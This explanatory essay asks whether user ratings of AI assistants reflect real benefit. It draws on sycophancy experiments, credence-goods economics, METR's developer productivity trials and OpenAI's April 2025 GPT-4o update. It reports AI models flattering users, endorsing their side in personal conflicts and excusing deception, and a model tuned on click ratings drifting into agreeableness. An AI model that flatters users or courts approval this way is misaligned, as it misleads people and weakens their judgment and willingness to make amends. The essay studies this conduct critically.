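*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past, and it either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version considered themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

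In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. Some were then told that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much, so their distrust did not lead them to correct for its slant.

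According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants also rated the agreeable and disapproving versions as equally objective. This is evidence against the idea that users notice a slant and correct for it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The models' wording may help hide the flattery. When a man asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions were "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

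### How both results could be true

The comparison condition explains part of the disagreement. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People therefore preferred approval to condemnation, as one would expect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group without a chatbot, so the disapproving version may have made people doubt themselves more than the agreeable one made them self-righteous. That would fit Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

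Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an assistant that mostly agreed with one that agreed even more. Both experiments would make sense if people's liking for agreement rises to a peak and then falls. Suppose that people's rating of a chatbot depends on $s$, the share of its arguments that support them:

$$r = 4 - 5(s - 0.65)^2$$

Raising the share from 62% to 77% then lowers the rating by 0.07 points, but a chatbot at 77% still scores 0.54 points higher than one at 30%. These numbers are invented, but in both experiments people preferred the version closest to commercial products. Conlon and Schwardmann modelled their ordinary chatbot on ChatGPT, and the agreeable version in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

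The comparison condition can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one. They were discussing personal dilemmas, where people probably want more agreement than they do about a tax bill. The assistant is also less able to help with such dilemmas. It can explain tax brackets to someone who doesn't understand them, but it has only one person's account of a quarrel. Participants in the 30-task experiment seem to have sensed this, since they asked for the chatbot more often on questions with a right answer than on moral ones.

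### When failure shows

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only after using them. The colour of a shirt is a search quality, and the taste of a tinned soup is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

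*The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the example of a taxi ride in an unfamiliar city. The passenger knows she has arrived, but not whether the driver took a longer route than necessary. Repairs and medical treatment have the same problem. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out that customers keep worrying after they pay, because a mechanic may have charged for work he didn't do or done work the car didn't need.

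The user's ability to judge an assistant's help varies in the same way:

| Request | When a bad answer shows | How clearly it points to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A script that renames files | Within seconds | Very clearly |
| A change to a large program | Sometimes months later | Fairly clearly, if someone traces the bug |
| A treatment for a rash | After days or weeks | Weakly, since the rash might have cleared anyway |
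| Whether to start a drug that prevents heart attacks | After years, if ever | Hardly at all |
| Whether to leave a partner | After months or years | Hardly at all, since nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |

Competition should work best near the top of the table. When a script fails, the assistant loses a good rating straight away, and a more persuasive explanation won't make the script run. But not all coding help belongs there. *The Economics of Credence Goods* includes software among its examples, and a program can run without errors while exposing customers' passwords.

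Health advice is harder to judge because people often recover by themselves. Suppose that 80% of rashes clear within two weeks without treatment and that a good cream raises this to 90%. An assistant that recommends a useless cream will still seem right four times out of five. A researcher would need about 200 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, far more cases than any one user would experience. Users' reports would therefore reflect little of a good cream's benefit.

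Life advice would be hard to evaluate even with a large study, because the right answer depends on the person. The user with the stalled career knows she wasn't promoted, but not whether she would have been without the assistant's plan. If most users are in this position, a more honest rival may struggle to attract them.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge tools whose results are in front of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by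 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and no assistant had to persuade them of this. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Speed isn't the same as satisfaction, and a developer might reasonably prefer two easy hours to a shorter stretch of hard work. But these were skilled people misjudging something they could time. A user has much less evidence for judging whether an assistant has improved her marriage.

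METR's later experiment suggests that the tools have improved. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers were now 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

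If the original developers really are 18% faster, their 2025 belief in a 20% gain would now be about right. Greater capability could close a gap in this way, by making an inflated belief come true. But people's beliefs have probably risen as well. In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

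METR doubts that the gains are that large. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. If so, that is an encouraging sign that people can correct their estimates once someone has measured the error. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or larger increase in value. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

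Some of the problems an assistant causes also fall on people other than the user, so a user who rates it highly may not be the person who has to fix its mistakes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

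### How users caught the April 2025 update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of users objecting to influence. OpenAI had added the reward signal from users' clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have made the model much more agreeable.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI overruled them because the update did well in a live test that measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

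OpenAI learned of the problem over the first weekend from user feedback and its own monitoring. On Sunday night, before the full rollback, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected its effects to be fairly subtle, so users noticed the problem without warning.

An average rating can easily miss dissatisfaction that a large public release reveals. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If 1% of them found the new version unbearable, that would be 5 million people. In a small test, the same 1% would hardly change the average, especially if the flattery pleased many of the others.

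The episode supports the optimistic view because users objected within days, OpenAI responded at once, and the embarrassment led to lasting changes. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.

But by Sunday, hardly anyone could have learned that the model's advice had turned out badly. Users were probably reacting to the flattery, which was visible in the text. They could also compare the new version with the one they had used earlier that week. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery through 20 small updates, nobody would have had such a clear comparison. Overconfidence in a well-argued answer about a career or a diagnosis would have been even harder to notice.

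We also hear only about influence that somebody detected. Suppose companies release ten models that raise ratings through influence, two crudely and eight subtly, and users catch only the two crude ones. The public record would then contain two scandals that users exposed quickly, just as it would if the eight subtle cases had never existed.

### Protests when the model was withdrawn

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which by then no longer had the April update. Users objected, and OpenAI restored access within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days of protest. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a friend or companion,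 and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on people trying to recreate the model in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 of the movement's posts by theme. The largest group, at 30%, covered people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI.

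The protesters may have been right that GPT-4o was better for them. Some had spent months learning how to get good work out of it, and people who relied on it professionally could judge at least some of the results. Others may have valued a model that made them feel good without helping them much. The posts aren't enough to tell these cases apart, and the people who wrote them may not be typical users. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag have a reason to express themselves strongly.

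The protests show that a company can learn from complaints what users like without learning whether their lives have improved. In April, users disliked the flattery and OpenAI reduced it. In August, users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI later said that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to dissatisfaction: leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Leaving is harder for someone who has built her work around one assistant or become attached to it. Habit, attachment or the effort of starting again can therefore keep some users with an assistant when another would serve them better.

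### Whether better AI also helps users notice

A more capable assistant may be better at influencing people, but it may also help them notice influence. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes markets in which experts regularly overcharge or defraud customers who know less than they do, and suggests that AI could give those customers easier access to expert knowledge. A patient who can't afford a second doctor can ask a second assistant in a few minutes. If greater capability helps users discount an assistant's influence as fast as that influence increases, the gap between reported and real satisfaction need not widen.

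A second assistant helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. If two assistants made such errors independently, both would side with the writer in 26% of cases. But if they had learned the same habits, the second would just agree with the first.

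A second opinion can make matters worse. If the user believes whichever assistant agrees with her, she gets the approval she wants 76% of the time by asking two independent assistants, compared with 51% by asking one. A second opinion protects her only if she takes disagreement seriously.

A user may do better by asking the same assistant twice and claiming to lean the opposite way the second time. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar comparison to measure sycophancy. In the ordinary chatbot's first reply, an argument was 23 percentage points more likely to appear if it favoured the user's stated leaning. By comparing the two answers, she would see more of the arguments on both sides and could also see how far the advice depended on her stated leaning.

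Independent evaluators can make such comparisons on a much larger scale. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models on 60 messages each and used a language model to grade the replies, a task that would have taken people far longer. Stronger evaluators may also be harder to fool, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with the stronger grader in their medical experiments.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and propose that regulators require tests of models' behaviour before release. Such tests could help a more honest company prove its advantage to customers who can't see it themselves. But they need to measure sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's many tests did in April 2025.

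An evaluator that looks only at conversations will also miss harms that appear later. It can detect whether an assistant flattered the user with the stalled career, but not whether the plan worked. Researchers would have to ask her months later and compare her with people who used a different assistant or none. Better models can make these studies cheaper to run and analyse, but researchers would still have to wait for her employer to decide on the promotion.
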